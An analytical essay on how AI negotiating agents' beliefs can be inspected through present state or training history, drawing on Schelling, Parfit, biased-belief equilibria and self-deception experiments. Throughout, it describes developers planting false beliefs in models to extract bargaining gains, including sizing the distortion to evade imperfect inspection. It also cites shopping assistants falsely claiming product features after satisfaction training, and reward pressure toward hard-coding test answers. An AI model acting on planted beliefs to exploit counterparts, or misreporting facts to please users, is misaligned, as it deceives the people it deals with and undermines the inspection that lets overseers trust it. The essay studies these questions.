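# Inspecting how an AI belief was formed as well as what the AI now believes

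## Two kinds of inspection and why they may disagree

Bargaining theory studies how parties divide a gain that neither can get alone. The division depends partly on each party's beliefs about its own prospects, since a party that expects to do well without a deal will hold out for more. People's beliefs are private and easy to misreport, but a negotiating partner, or an auditor working for it, may be able to examine what an AI system actually believes, and perhaps also the training that produced that belief. A belief can look solid in one of these inspections and suspect in the other.

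AI agents already bargain for people. In December 2025, in an experiment called Project Deal, about seventy employees of the AI company Anthropic let its Claude agents buy and sell for them for a week. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000. The paper also points out that a buyer's agent works better if it knows that its user hopes to pay $500 but would go to $1,000, but a seller's agent that learned the second figure would know how far it could push. An agent's belief about its own limits is therefore worth money to anyone who can read or set it.

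### A division of ten

Suppose that agents A and B have 10 units to divide. Each has a fallback, which is what it gets if they make no deal. *PieArena* (2026), a benchmark for AI negotiators, defines this as the walk-away payoff and notes that a rational negotiator should not accept less. By convention, each agent gets its fallback plus half of what remains after both fallbacks are subtracted. For A's fallback, the calculation uses the value A believes. If B's fallback is *b* and A believes its own is *a*, then A's share is *a* + (10 − *a* − *b*)/2.

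Both true fallbacks are 0, so A gets 5 if its beliefs are accurate. If A instead sincerely believes that its fallback is 6, perhaps because it thinks a rival buyer is waiting, B reads that belief and sees that A will refuse anything below 6. They split the remaining 4 units equally, so A gets 8 and B gets 2. For each unit by which A overestimates its fallback, half a unit moves from B to A.

The trick works only if A sincerely holds the belief and B can see that. If A only feigns the belief, B can tell, and A gets 5, as before. If A is sincere but B cannot see it, B offers 5, A refuses, and both get 0, because the rival buyer does not exist. The trick would also fail if B came to believe in a fallback of 6 too, because the two claims would add up to 12 and no division of 10 could satisfy both.

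The halving rule is an idealisation, and real models follow it unevenly. Erdogan and colleagues had pairs of agents bargain over a single good and scored each outcome from 0 (no deal) to 1 (an even split of the gains). When the agents learned each other's exact values, rather than only whether a profitable price existed, the average score rose from 0.71 to 0.83 for GPT-6 Sol and fell from 0.71 to 0.17 for Grok 4.7. The disclosed values were true, so the experiment did not test false beliefs, but it suggests that the 8 and the 2 depend on which model is bargaining.

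A *distorted belief* departs from what the evidence supports, in a direction that can benefit its holder or the holder's *principal*, meaning the person, company or earlier version of the system on whose behalf it bargains. In *sincere distortion* the system holds such a belief and acts on it, while in *feigned distortion* it professes the belief but internally represents the truth. The *counterpart*, here B, is the agent that inspects the system and then deals with it. So far B has used *present-state inspection*, which means examining what A now believes. B might do this through A's behaviour, its activations (the numbers a network computes while processing a text) or its weights (the numbers that training has fixed in the network). In this example, present-state inspection makes feigning useless and lets A gain 3 extra units through sincere distortion.

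Game theory studies a similar set-up called an open-source game, in which each player submits a program and reads the other's before play begins. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) had language models write such programs, and it contrasts the code, which an opponent can read and test, with opaque neural weights. But even perfectly legible code shows only what the program will do, not why its author wrote it that way.

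Suppose B can also read A's training record. It contains several thousand documents about the rival buyer, all of which A's developer commissioned so that A would believe it had a fallback of 6. Reading that record is *history inspection*, which means examining how a belief arose through training data, edits, rewards, self-modification and the choices of those who built the system. A's present state hasn't changed, and A will still refuse 5, but B now knows that the belief came from someone who stood to gain from it.

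History inspection can clear a belief as well as discredit it. A might believe it has a fallback of 6 because a rival buyer is offering 6, because a buyer offered 6 last month and then withdrew without telling A, or because A's developer invented the buyer. A could look identical under present-state inspection in all three cases. In the second case, A is wrong, but its belief fits the evidence it had, so it made an honest mistake and nobody distorted its belief.

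A may keep its gain even after B has read the record, because if B now insists on 5, A walks away and B gets 0 instead of 2. But if A's developer had known in advance that B would insist on 5, it would have had no reason to train the belief. Both observations are correct, and much of the disagreement is about which of them should guide B.

### Fixing what A will accept, and persuading B

The example doesn't say whether B knows A's true fallback, and this matters a lot. Even if B knows it is 0, B may still concede the 8, because A will walk away from anything under 6 regardless of its real alternatives. In that case, the false belief benefits A by fixing what A will accept, and B doesn't have to share it.

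Suppose instead that B doesn't know A's fallback and takes A's belief as evidence that the rival buyer exists. Then the belief also helps A by persuading B that it is true. A belief can help through persuasion alone. Imagine that A is selling a machine, would take almost any price for it, and sincerely believes that it will run for another ten years. The belief doesn't make A hold out for a higher price, but B may pay more because A has operated the machine and ought to know. If B finds out that the owner trained A to think so, B loses most of its reason to pay more. It is much less clear that the discovery should matter when the belief works by making A hold out.

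In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) drew a closely related distinction between two kinds of fooling. One is deceiving about facts, as when a buyer lies about his income. The other is purely tactical, as when a buyer is firmly resolved not to pay more than $16,000 for a house, even though the seller knows he would pay up to $20,000. Schelling's advice to such a buyer was to make the lower limit true by placing an irrevocable, certified bet with a third party. Under the bet, he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. After that, he only has to show the seller the facts.

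This is a *commitment*, a fixed disposition to act in a certain way that others can see and that its holder cannot easily undo. The bet works even though its history is fully public and the seller knows exactly why the buyer made it. Schelling allows for one exception, a seller so enraged that he withholds the house out of spite.

Schelling also remarks in the essay that ignorance can be a strength. Someone facing a threat might pretend not to understand it, but "best of all may be genuine ignorance, obstinacy, or simple disbelief", because the real thing is more convincing to the potential threatener. The ignorance has to show before the other side commits itself, and if it fails to persuade, both sides lose. (This is the case above in which B cannot see A's belief and both get 0.) Schelling also described a threatener who pretends to believe, mistakenly, that carrying out the threat would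 do him little harm. Conrads and Irlenbusch (2011), in *Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining*, later tested the conjecture about ignorance in the laboratory, and Heller and Winter (2020), in *Biased-Belief Equilibrium*, built a theory in which distorted beliefs serve as commitments.

The bet binds the buyer however clearly he sees his situation, but A's belief binds A only while A holds it. B could show A the training record, and A might then stop believing.

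### What it means for a language model to believe something

All this assumes that an AI system has beliefs for B to read. Philosophers dispute whether language models do, but bargaining needs only a modest, testable sense of the word. In this sense, a system believes a claim to the extent that treating it as believing the claim predicts what it will say and do. Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They took 500 cases in each of three settings (screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting social science experiments) and asked each model for 16 different outputs per case, including probabilities, decisions and bets. They inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from some of its answers and used it to predict the rest. The predictions put the held-out answers in the right order roughly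 80 to 95% of the time for highly capable models, but much less often for weaker ones.

In this sense, an A that believes its fallback is 6 will not only say "six" but also refuse 5, turn down bets that assume it has no fallback, and plan around the 6 units it expects. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) adds four criteria for calling an internal representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Use matters most to B, because a representation that B can find in A's activations but that plays no part in A's choices does not help B predict what A will accept.

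Smolin and Wilder found that a model's beliefs can shift meaningfully as it reasons through a case, so the copy of A halfway through a negotiation may not believe what the underlying model believed when B inspected it.

Feigned distortion, or something close to it, already occurs without anyone planning it. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied shopping assistants before and after training that rewarded them for satisfying users. When the assistant had no information on whether a product had the feature the user wanted, one model said that it did in 20.9% of cases before this training and 84.5% afterwards. The model's internal estimates changed far less than its claims did. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become uncommitted to reporting the truth rather than confused about it. They used a narrow measure of internal belief, the probability a model gave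 to each option in a multiple-choice question, and indifference to the truth is not quite the same as deliberately asserting a falsehood. Still, a counterpart that relied only on the model's claims would have been badly misled.

Telling the two kinds of distortion apart is harder when someone has trained a model to act convinced. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, warn that behaviour alone cannot distinguish a model that believes a claim from one that has learned to go along with it. They therefore also decoded the model's intermediate activations into words and measured how strongly terms like "false" and "wrong" appeared while it answered. Others train a *probe*, a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to identify what the model represents as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, combined probes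 with direct challenges and found that models tend to abandon beliefs supplied by a prompt when challenged, but often keep those instilled by further training.

### What a training history contains

A language model's history begins with pre-training, which Anthropic describes as learning to predict what comes next in documents such as books, news articles and code. Further stages follow, and *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a paper on what developers disclose about pre-training, uses a definition that counts any identifiable step that substantively changes the model as a stage. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes Swiss models with a fairly complete public record of this history. The developers released the training datasets, the code, copies of the model from successive stages, the pairs of better and worse answers from which it learned preferences, and the charter that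 guided its alignment. Xu and colleagues note that even the strongest openly released models typically come as weights without these other materials.

A distorted belief can enter a model in several ways, most directly through its training data. *Synthetic document finetuning*, the method behind A's several thousand documents, trains a model further on generated texts that all assume a chosen claim is true. A developer can also edit the network without any training, by finding where it stores a single fact and overwriting that fact. A system able to modify itself might do either on its own initiative, in which case the principal is its own earlier version.

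Rewards are less obvious, since they can instil a false belief that nobody wrote down. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training shapes what AI systems pursue, describes a well-meaning coding model that loses reward because it will not hard-code the answer to a faulty test. Training might make the model want to hard-code answers, or it might leave the model's aims unchanged and make it believe that the developers wanted hard-coding. Something similar could happen to A if its rewards came from bargaining against counterparts that could read it, because versions of A that overrated their fallback would earn more reward.

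The essay also stresses that developers test their models and choose which to deploy. Suppose A's developer trains twenty candidates on honest data and releases the one that wins the largest shares. That candidate may win because it happens to overrate its fallback, even if no document or reward in its own training involved the number 6. A history that left out the nineteen rejected candidates would show no problem.

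### Four positions

There are four positions on what B should do when it finds that A's belief is sincere but that A's history contains a motive for instilling it. The first is that only the present belief matters, so B should take its 2 because A will refuse less than 6 however it formed the belief. The second is that, given a known incentive, B should no longer treat A's conviction as evidence that the rival buyer exists. The third is that B should refuse to reward a deliberate distortion, even if it loses the deal, so that developers gain nothing by producing one. The fourth is that B should accept some attitudes that a developer installs openly, such as a resolve to turn down lopsided offers, because they need not rest on any falsehood and B could reasonably want the same for itself.

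## The view that only the present belief matters

Reading A's training record doesn't give B any new options. B can still only accept 2 and let A have 8, or insist on 5 and get nothing. In economics, an agent's *best response* is the action that gives it the most, taking the other side's behaviour as fixed. To work out its best response, B has to predict what A will accept, and A's present belief is enough for that. B preferred 2 to 0 before it read the record, and the record gives it no reason to reverse that preference.

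B doesn't have to approve of any of this. It can be certain that the rival buyer is made up and think the developer is a swindler. Similarly, a driver who finds a tree across the road will still take the detour after learning that somebody felled it on purpose, because refusing would only leave him stuck.

Taken strictly, the argument does not quite support the 8. A's belief rules out deals below 6, but dividing the other 4 units is what Schelling called pure bargaining, in which any point in a range is better for both sides than no deal and each side concedes only because it expects the other not to. If A will accept anything above 6, B could offer 6.1 and keep 3.9. So even a B that cares only about its own share could offer A less when A's belief was planted than when it was honest, as long as the offer stays above 6. A's developer would still profit, since an accurate A would have got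 5.

### Binding oneself in full view

Schelling's explanation of why self-imposed limits work starts from that range. If each party would rather retreat than lose the deal, and both know it, neither can credibly refuse to retreat. One party can settle the outcome by visibly and irreversibly giving up its ability to retreat. Schelling compared this to the "last clear chance", a legal doctrine about accidents which recognises that one party may lose the power to prevent a collision before the other does. A driver who speeds up until he can no longer stop leaves the last clear chance to the other driver. If the other driver has noticed, he has to yield, whether the first was reckless, calculating or having a heart attack.

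In several of Schelling's examples, anyone can see that somebody created the limit on purpose. Before wage talks, union officials tell their members that the company could pay $2 an hour and that only incompetent negotiators would settle for much less, so that they cannot come back with $1.60. A buyer sends an agent whose board of directors has authorised at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. The second example is close to A's situation, because a principal gives its agent a limit that the agent cannot change and lets the other side see it. Schelling's evidence comes from observation rather than experiment. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalled that he thought of the idea in graduate school and then saw it confirmed continually during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

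A false belief is an odder kind of limit than a board resolution, since it works by making the agent wrong. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) describes an extreme version, which he named after Schelling. An armed man orders a householder to open a safe full of gold and threatens to shoot the householder's children one by one. Refusing is dangerous, but so is giving in, because the man would then have a reason to kill the witnesses. The householder swallows a drug that makes him thoroughly irrational for a short time. He reels about the room, says that he loves his children and so would like the man to kill them, and begs for more when the man tortures him. Threats no longer achieve anything, and the robber can only flee.

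The robber sees the householder drink, so he can tell what state his victim is in, how it came about and why, but none of this helps him. Parfit himself used the case to show that it can be rational to make oneself irrational. He denied that this makes the resulting acts rational, or that having good reason to acquire a belief shows the belief to be correct. B can reason in the same way about A. The developer may have had an excellent motive for planting A's belief in a fallback of 6, but the belief is still false and B still has to deal with it.

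The drug differs from a belief in that the householder would stay crazy even if someone reminded him of the bottle. Parfit also mentions a man with a fatal illness who pays a hypnotist to convince him that he is healthy. The man could not keep this conviction if he remembered the hypnotist. The robbery therefore shows that a commitment can survive B's learning its origin, but not that A's belief would survive A's learning it.

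An agent that always reasons as B has so far fits the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo's definition of a "consequentialist" in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). Consequentialists in this sense choose entirely by expected consequences, so they don't care whether someone's malicious past behaviour produced the options in front of them. They conform to the incentives that others set up, "regardless of the history of those incentives", unless they are worried enough about their reputation. Kokotajlo calls them cowards for this, and also bullies, because they will happily threaten anyone who seems likely to give in.

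Kokotajlo meant the description as a warning. Among such agents, whoever commits first can control those who commit later, where "first" means first in the order in which agents learn about each other, not first in time. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit early, before it has thought carefully. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that both resolve to punish bullying heavily but use different formulas for a fair division, so a request that one considers reasonable counts as bullying to the other. Years later they meet and end up at war. He held these claims tentatively and did not say that disaster was likely. In the division of ten, the deal would fail in the same way if B's developer also planted a belief in a fallback of 6. The race doesn't change B's calculation, because once A has committed and B has not, 2 is still better than 0. But when agents are known to calculate this way,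 everyone else has a reason to commit before they do.

### Distorted beliefs in equilibrium

Heller and Winter turned this kind of reasoning into a general theory of when false beliefs benefit their holders. Their players are mistaken about each other's behavior rather than about their own fallbacks, so the theory applies to A and B only by analogy. In both cases, though, a false belief changes what its holder does, and the other side adjusts.

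Each player in the theory has a distortion function, which takes what the opponent really does and returns what the player believes the opponent does. A function that returns its input unchanged describes an accurate player. A function that returns the same answer whatever the opponent does describes what Heller and Winter call a blind belief. A pair of distortion functions and a pair of actions form a *biased-belief equilibrium* if they meet two conditions:

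1. Each player's action is a best response to what that player believes the other is doing.
2. Each distortion function is a best response to the other one. A player who switched to a different function, and whose opponent then adjusted, could not count on a higher real payoff.

Heller and Winter also require that when an opponent does more, a player never perceives the opponent as doing less. And they don't let an opponent punish a switch that it cannot perceive. When they drop either restriction, almost any outcome can be an equilibrium in large classes of games, so the theory's predictions depend on both.

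In one of their examples, two firms sell the same product, and each chooses an output between 0 and 1. The price is 1 minus their combined output, and production costs nothing. A firm that makes *x* while its rival makes *y* therefore earns *x*(1 − *x* − *y*). If it believes its rival is making *y*, its best response is to make (1 − *y*)/2. If both firms have accurate beliefs about each other's output, each makes 1/3, the price is 1/3, and each earns 1/9.

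If firm 1 instead has a blind belief that firm 2 produces nothing, it produces 1/2, as a monopolist would. Firm 2, which is still accurate, sees this and cuts its own output to 1/4. The price falls to 1/4, so firm 1 earns 1/8 and firm 2 earns 1/16. Firm 1 earns less than the 1/4 it expected, but more than the 1/9 it would have earned with an accurate belief.

This outcome also meets the second condition. Firm 2 cannot gain by adopting a delusion of its own, because firm 1 will produce 1/2 regardless and firm 2's best reply is 1/4. Firm 1 cannot gain by changing its belief, because firm 2 always adapts to firm 1's real output, which makes 1/2 the most profitable output for firm 1.

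Two accurate firms, by contrast, are not in equilibrium. Each reads its rival carefully and adapts, so either could exploit the other and earn more by becoming deluded. The even split can survive if, for instance, each firm believes, whatever the evidence, that the other makes 1/3. If firm 1 then raised its output to 1/2, firm 2 would still make 1/3, and firm 1 would earn only 1/12.

Heller and Winter prove that every game has an equilibrium of this kind, with one stubborn player and one accurate one, but stubbornness doesn't always help. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, distorted beliefs don't change either side's payoff. (Dividing ten units is not zero-sum, because a failed deal leaves both sides worse off.) In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does best by defecting whatever it believes about the other, so its beliefs make no difference.

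Sometimes the other player gains too. In another example, two firms at opposite ends of a street compete on price. If both have accurate beliefs about the other's price, each charges 1 and earns 1/2. If each believes the other is charging 3 when it is charging 2, both charge 2 and earn 1, at their customers' expense. Neither firm has reason to complain about its rival's false belief, however it was formed, but B does because everything A gains comes out of B's share.

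### Designed and accidental biases

A distortion can meet both conditions whatever its source, and Heller and Winter describe two possible sources in detail. In one, each player is a principal with accurate beliefs who picks a distortion function for an agent. The agents then play each other, and each can observe the other's bias. The principals choose purely for profit, as A's developer did when it commissioned the documents.

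In the other, nobody chooses anything. Members of two large populations meet in random pairs, and a few acquire a new bias by accident. Their opponents recognise them as a distinct group and gradually adapt to their behaviour, without needing to know their beliefs. Newcomers tend to copy whoever has earned the highest real payoffs, so a bias that raises those payoffs will spread. For A, this resembles training by reward, or a developer building twenty candidates and releasing the one that wins the largest shares.

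Heller and Winter prove in an online appendix that exactly the same combinations of biases and actions are stable whether principals design the biases or the biases spread by imitation. In either case, Firm 2 earns 1/16 by cutting its output and would earn less by doing anything else.

This is good support for the view that history changes nothing, but part of the result comes from how Heller and Winter set up the problem. Their players react only to what an opponent does, and a distortion function has no input for the opponent's reasons. The model therefore excludes a counterpart that concedes to accidental biases but refuses deliberate ones. A principal facing such a counterpart would lose its reason for designing a bias.

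### When the counterpart reads the belief only some of the time

B's inspection may be unreliable. In the same appendix, Heller and Winter assume that the counterpart notices a changed bias only with probability *p* and otherwise carries on as usual. In the game of two outputs, firm 1 then does best with a milder delusion. Its profit is (2 − *p*)/(2(3 − *p*)²), which rises from 1/9 if firm 2 never notices to 1/8 if it always does. When *p* is 1/2, firm 1 believes that firm 2 is producing 0.2 when it is really producing 0.3. Firm 1 earns 0.12, almost two thirds of the way from 1/9 to 1/8, and firm 2 earns 0.09.

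In this game, any chance *p* of being noticed makes some slight distortion worthwhile, and the best size of distortion grows with *p*. Better inspection of present beliefs therefore increases the reward for distorting them.

Bargaining is riskier, because the deal can fail if B doesn't read A's belief. If A believes its fallback is 6, it gets 8 when B reads the belief and 0 when B misses it. On average, this beats the 5 that an accurate A would get only if B reads the belief more than five times in eight. A smaller distortion avoids this risk. If A believes its fallback is 4.9, it gets 7.45 when B reads the belief and still accepts 5 when B misses it. A developer that doubts B's instruments should therefore plant the smaller belief.

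### What a visible origin can add

The history of a commitment can also make it more convincing. Schelling mentions trucks with signs saying that the driver does not control the alarm or the lock. He also describes police officers who carry numbered tickets that nobody can erase, and who write down a car's licence number before speaking to the driver, so that any threat from the driver comes too late. In both cases someone set the limit on purpose and benefits from letting people know. A thief who thought the driver had merely mislaid the key might try to make him look for it.

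The same can be true of A. If B knows only that A believes there is a rival buyer, the belief might come from an out-of-date message, and B could reasonably expect A to drop it after seeing proof that the buyer has withdrawn. If the record contains thousands of documents, followed by tests in which the developer challenged the belief and A kept it, B has more reason to expect the belief to last until the deal closes. Slocum and colleagues found that models often keep trained beliefs when challenged but tend to abandon prompted ones, which supports that inference.

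Even if B cares only about consequences, A's history is useful to B as evidence about what A will do next, and that evidence can be favorable or unfavorable.

### Beliefs that the principal can still correct

Suppose the record also shows that A's developer kept a copy of A from before the extra training and can swap it in within the hour. B can now refuse to give up 8 and wait. The developer, unlike A, knows that there is no rival buyer and that a failed deal is worth 0. Once the developer sees that B won't move, it does better to restore the accurate A and take 5. A still sincerely holds its belief, and B can read it perfectly, but the belief no longer commits A's side to demanding 8.

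Schelling noticed the same weakness in the house buyer's bet. The seller can find the third party and offer a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet, threatening otherwise to sell for $16,000, which would leave the third party with nothing. The bet then only moves the negotiation to the third party. It works better if the third party is hard to reach, or if the buyer has bet with so many people that the seller cannot afford to gather them all.

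Economists have made this exact by studying principals who hire agents under contract. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2008), in *Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts*, work through a game in which a proposer divides 3 units and can offer the responder either 1 or 2. The responder accepts, or rejects and leaves both with nothing. A responder playing for itself accepts either offer, so the proposer offers 1. It would like to be known for rejecting 1, so it hires an agent under a contract that makes rejecting 1 worthwhile for the agent. The outcome depends on the terms:

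| The responder's contract with its agent | Proposer and responder can end up with |
|---|---|
| No agent | 2 and 1 |
| Public and fixed | 1 and 2 |
| Secret and fixed | 2 and 1, or 1 and 2 |
| Open to renegotiation, public or secret | 2 and 1 |
| Open to renegotiation, but the responder cannot see the offer | 1 and 2 becomes possible again |

A public, fixed contract works as the house buyer's bet was supposed to, but it stops working if it can be renegotiated. Once the proposer has offered 1, a rejection would destroy a unit that the responder and its agent could have shared, so both would rather cancel the contract. The proposer knows this and offers 1, even if the original contract is public.

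Secrecy is less damaging. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argued that secret contracts leave a game's Nash equilibria (outcomes in which each side's action is a best response to the other's) unchanged if everyone knows that an ideal contract exists and that principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. That fits the third row. Even without an agent, one Nash equilibrium has the proposer offering 2 because it believes an empty threat to reject 1. A secret contract can give the agent a reason to carry out the threat, but it adds no new outcome. Katz also noted that his conditions typically fail, and that terms meant only to motivate an agent or share risk with it may then commit the agent as a side effect. *Unobserved Delegation* describes further cases in which hidden delegation benefits the principal, depending on whether the agent has incentives or instructions,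 whether the game can repeat, and how likely the other side is to observe the arrangement.

The last row of the table is the most useful for thinking about A. The agent collects whatever the responder's side wins, and pays the responder 2 after accepting an offer or 0.5 after rejecting one. Given an offer of 1, the agent loses 1 by accepting and only 0.5 by rejecting, so it rejects. It would renegotiate, but the responder cannot distinguish this agent from one that has received an offer of 2 and wants to keep some of it. The responder therefore turns down anything that pays it less than 2, and the commitment holds. Such ignorance does not always preserve the commitment. Gerratana and Koçkesen give a second, very similar game in which the commitment collapses because the agent can offer its principal a flat payment that beats the old contract whatever the other player has done.

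A developer that runs thousands of negotiations at once may be in the responder's position. When one stalls, the developer may not be able to tell whether B is bluffing or will never go above 5, so it may leave A alone. To exploit the fact that A is correctable, B has to reach the developer and convince it.

A's belief also helps the commitment. A hired agent knows that it is giving up a unit and asks for new terms, but A will never ask because it thinks it can get 6 units elsewhere. Any correction has to come from someone who knows better. If A modified itself, and neither an accurate copy nor an informed principal remains, there may be nobody who would want to undo the change.

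Reversibility also hurts B if the developer changes A's belief after B inspects it. Gerratana and Koçkesen summarise a model by Caillaud and colleagues (1995) in which principals announce contracts publicly and can then rewrite them in secret. Whether the announcement commits anyone depends on how each side's best response changes with the other's action, and on whether each side's actions help or hurt the other. In the division of ten, a developer could show B the deluded A and then secretly restore the accurate one, and B would concede 8 to a model that would have accepted 5.

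A belief may be free for the developer to change, impossible for anyone to change, or somewhere in between. Dutta (2024) models bargainers who can retreat from a demand, but only at a cost, so their ability to commit depends on what they have demanded. They either make compatible demands and agree at once, or make incompatible ones and go through a delay before one side concedes at a cost. If B refuses, the developer gets 0 by leaving A's belief in place, or 5 units minus the cost of correcting it. The belief binds if correction would cost more than 5 units or take too long to save the deal.

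Technical difficulty is only part of what makes an edit hard to reverse. Schelling observed that a union that deals with many employers can resist a concession more convincingly than one that deals with a single employer, because the other employers would demand the same concession. Similarly, a developer with thousands of copies of A on the market might refuse to restore the accurate version for B even if it could do so in an hour, since every other counterpart that found out would hold out too.

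## The view that a known incentive strips a belief of its value as evidence

When A is selling the machine, its conviction that the machine will run for another ten years can raise the price only by persuading B. On the second view, B should stop counting that conviction as evidence once it learns that the owner, who profits from a higher price, would have produced it whether or not it was true. B can accept that A is sincere and therefore not lying, but A's sincerity is evidence about the machine only if A's beliefs about machines tend to follow the facts.

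### Deceiving oneself to deceive others

The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. An inflated opinion of one's own abilities leads to harmful mistakes, and Trivers thought it persists because it also brings this social benefit. *Strategically delusional* (Soldà, Ke and colleagues, 2019) describes two advantages that self-deceivers have over bluffers in the version of the theory that Trivers developed with the psychologist William von Hippel. Self-deceivers don't have to keep in mind both what they believe and what they want others to believe, and they don't risk letting that effort show, for instance by being slow to come up with arguments.

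Van der Weele and Schwardmann write in *Show me someone without an ego, and I'll show you a loser* that the crucial element of the theory is that people truly believe their self-deceptions. The distortion is therefore sincere, and watching for hesitation and fidgeting is a crude way to inspect a person's present state. A counterpart that could read an AI's activations, but checked only what the AI now believes, would reward self-deception more than any human lie detector does.

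Listeners do well to trust sincere confidence as long as most confident people have good grounds for it, and a self-deceiver exploits this trust. But if listeners knew how much his motive had raised his confidence, they could discount his confidence by that amount. Deceiving himself would then no longer help him persuade them, and he would still make the mistakes that come with overrating himself.

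### How far B should lower its estimate

The rival buyer from the division of ten shows how large the correction should be. Before inspecting A, B thinks there is a 0.2 chance that the buyer exists and A's fallback is truly worth 6. Suppose that an honest learner, meaning an A whose beliefs come only from ordinary evidence, would come to believe in the buyer with probability 0.9 if the buyer exists and 0.1 if not. B finds that A believes in the buyer. The probability that the buyer exists and A believes in it is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the probability that A believes in a buyer who doesn't exist is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. B's new estimate that the buyer exists is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69.

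Now suppose the record shows that the developer would have trained the belief into A whether or not there was a buyer. B then learns nothing from finding the belief in A, and its estimate stays at 0.2. If B can't tell which kind of A it has, it has to average over the two kinds.

| B's chance that the developer planted the belief regardless | A believes, if the buyer exists | A believes, if there is no buyer | B's estimate that the buyer exists |
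|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.19 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |

Even a small suspicion that the belief was planted greatly weakens it as evidence. Honest mistakes are rare in this example, so a one in ten chance of planting nearly doubles the number of ways A could be wrong. The belief can even be slight evidence that there is no buyer. If the developer plants it only when there is no buyer, B's estimate of the chance that there is one falls to 0.18.

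None of these numbers changes what A will accept, so discounting A's belief stops it from persuading B but doesn't weaken A's commitment. B's estimate matters a great deal, however, when the developer can restore an accurate A. Suppose B must either concede the 8 or hold firm at 5. If B holds firm and there is no rival buyer, the developer backs down and B gets 5. If there is a rival, A's side deals with the rival and B gets nothing. If B puts the probability of a rival at *p*, holding firm is worth 5(1 − *p*) on average, against a certain 2 from conceding, so B should concede only if *p* is above 0.6. B should therefore concede at an estimate of 0.69 but not at 0.54. In this case, a one in ten suspicion of planting would be enough to make B hold firm.

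### Knowing the motive without seeing the record

This discount also hurts an honest developer with a real buyer. If B thinks there is an even chance that A's belief was planted, that belief, though correct, raises B's confidence that the buyer is real only to 0.30, and B will probably insist on 5 and lose the deal. The developer would like to open its training record, since a clean one would bring B's confidence back to 0.69.

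Without access to the record, B's suspicion doesn't deter planting either. If A does *not* believe in the buyer, B's estimate falls to about 0.03 however suspicious B was beforehand, because B would have found a planted belief. So a developer facing a B in the third row of the table is certain to get an estimate of 0.30 by planting the belief. Training A honestly gets 0.30 about a quarter of the time and 0.03 otherwise, an average of about 0.10. If planting has no downside for developers, they will do it and B will come to expect it. B's estimate will then stay at 0.2 whatever A believes, so planting won't fool anyone, but an agent's beliefs won't be useful as evidence either.

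When B reads each record, a planted belief leaves B's estimate at 0.2. Honest training leaves it at 0.69 about a quarter of the time and at 0.03 the rest, which also averages 0.2, so the developer no longer raises B's average estimate by planting a belief. The second view therefore discourages distortion more when B can inspect the particular history than when B knows only that sellers like high prices.

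Schwardmann and van der Weele (2017), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, raise a related worry about screening people. If people deceive themselves to deceive others better, attempts to detect their private information may lead them to cultivate biased beliefs, and an "arms race" between detection and deception could follow.

### Job interviews in Munich

Schwardmann and van der Weele tested Trivers's theory in two experiments with 688 participants in all. In the first, 288 people spent ten minutes on an intelligence test made up of visual puzzles. The experimenters sorted them into groups of four, then told half of them that they would be "contestants" in short job interviews. A contestant would earn €15 if another participant, playing an employer, ranked them in the top two of their group. The other half did not yet know about the interviews.

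Everyone then stated in private how likely they were to be in the top two. They had the best chance of winning €3 if they reported what they really thought, so they had no financial reason to exaggerate. Since half of the participants were in the top two, an accurate average would have been 50%. The uninformed group averaged 57.8% and the contestants 62.0%.

That gap of 4.2 percentage points only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it falls short without one very pessimistic member of the uninformed group. The second experiment, with 400 people, gives stronger evidence of the effect. Participants who did not know about the interviews averaged 54.4%, and those who did averaged 60.8%. The effect was also larger among participants who thought that confidence wins over employers, as Trivers's theory predicts, but the statistical support for this is weak. Schwardmann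 and van der Weele looked for other explanations, such as guilt about lying or a wish to look consistent to the experimenter, and found no evidence for them.

The first experiment also tested whether confidence benefits the people who have it. Confident people may differ from others in looks or manner, so the experimenters varied confidence at random by showing each contestant a ball drawn from an urn. The urn held 15 black balls and 5 red ones if the contestant was in the top two, and the reverse if not. Two contestants with the same true result could therefore get opposite news by chance. Each contestant then met four employers and told each one, in a single sentence, the percentage chance that he or she was in the top two. The employers could earn up to €10 by judging correctly.

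Among contestants with the same true result, a black ball raised private confidence by about 18 percentage points and the employers' evaluation by nearly 6, so each extra point of confidence raised the evaluation by about a third of a point. Part of this effect came from the higher numbers that confident contestants announced, and roughly as much came from how they delivered them.

Together, the two results suggest that the prospect of €15 did very little to improve contestants' evaluations. It raised confidence by 4 to 6 points, which at this rate would add one or two points to an evaluation. The second experiment could have shown this effect directly, because it told half of the contestants about the interviews before they stated their beliefs and the other half afterwards. Those who learned early did no better with employers. The gap in confidence had almost disappeared by the end of the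 interviews, apparently because the others also became more confident once they heard about the interviews.

### What the employers knew

These results would count against the second view if employers knew about the contestants' motive and failed to allow for it. They very probably did know. Schwardmann and van der Weele report that all participants received the interview instructions, and contestants in a job interview have an obvious reason to impress. However, the paper reproduces only the announcement that promised contestants €15, so it is unclear whether employers saw that figure. The experiment also had no comparison group of employers who thought that contestants had nothing to gain.

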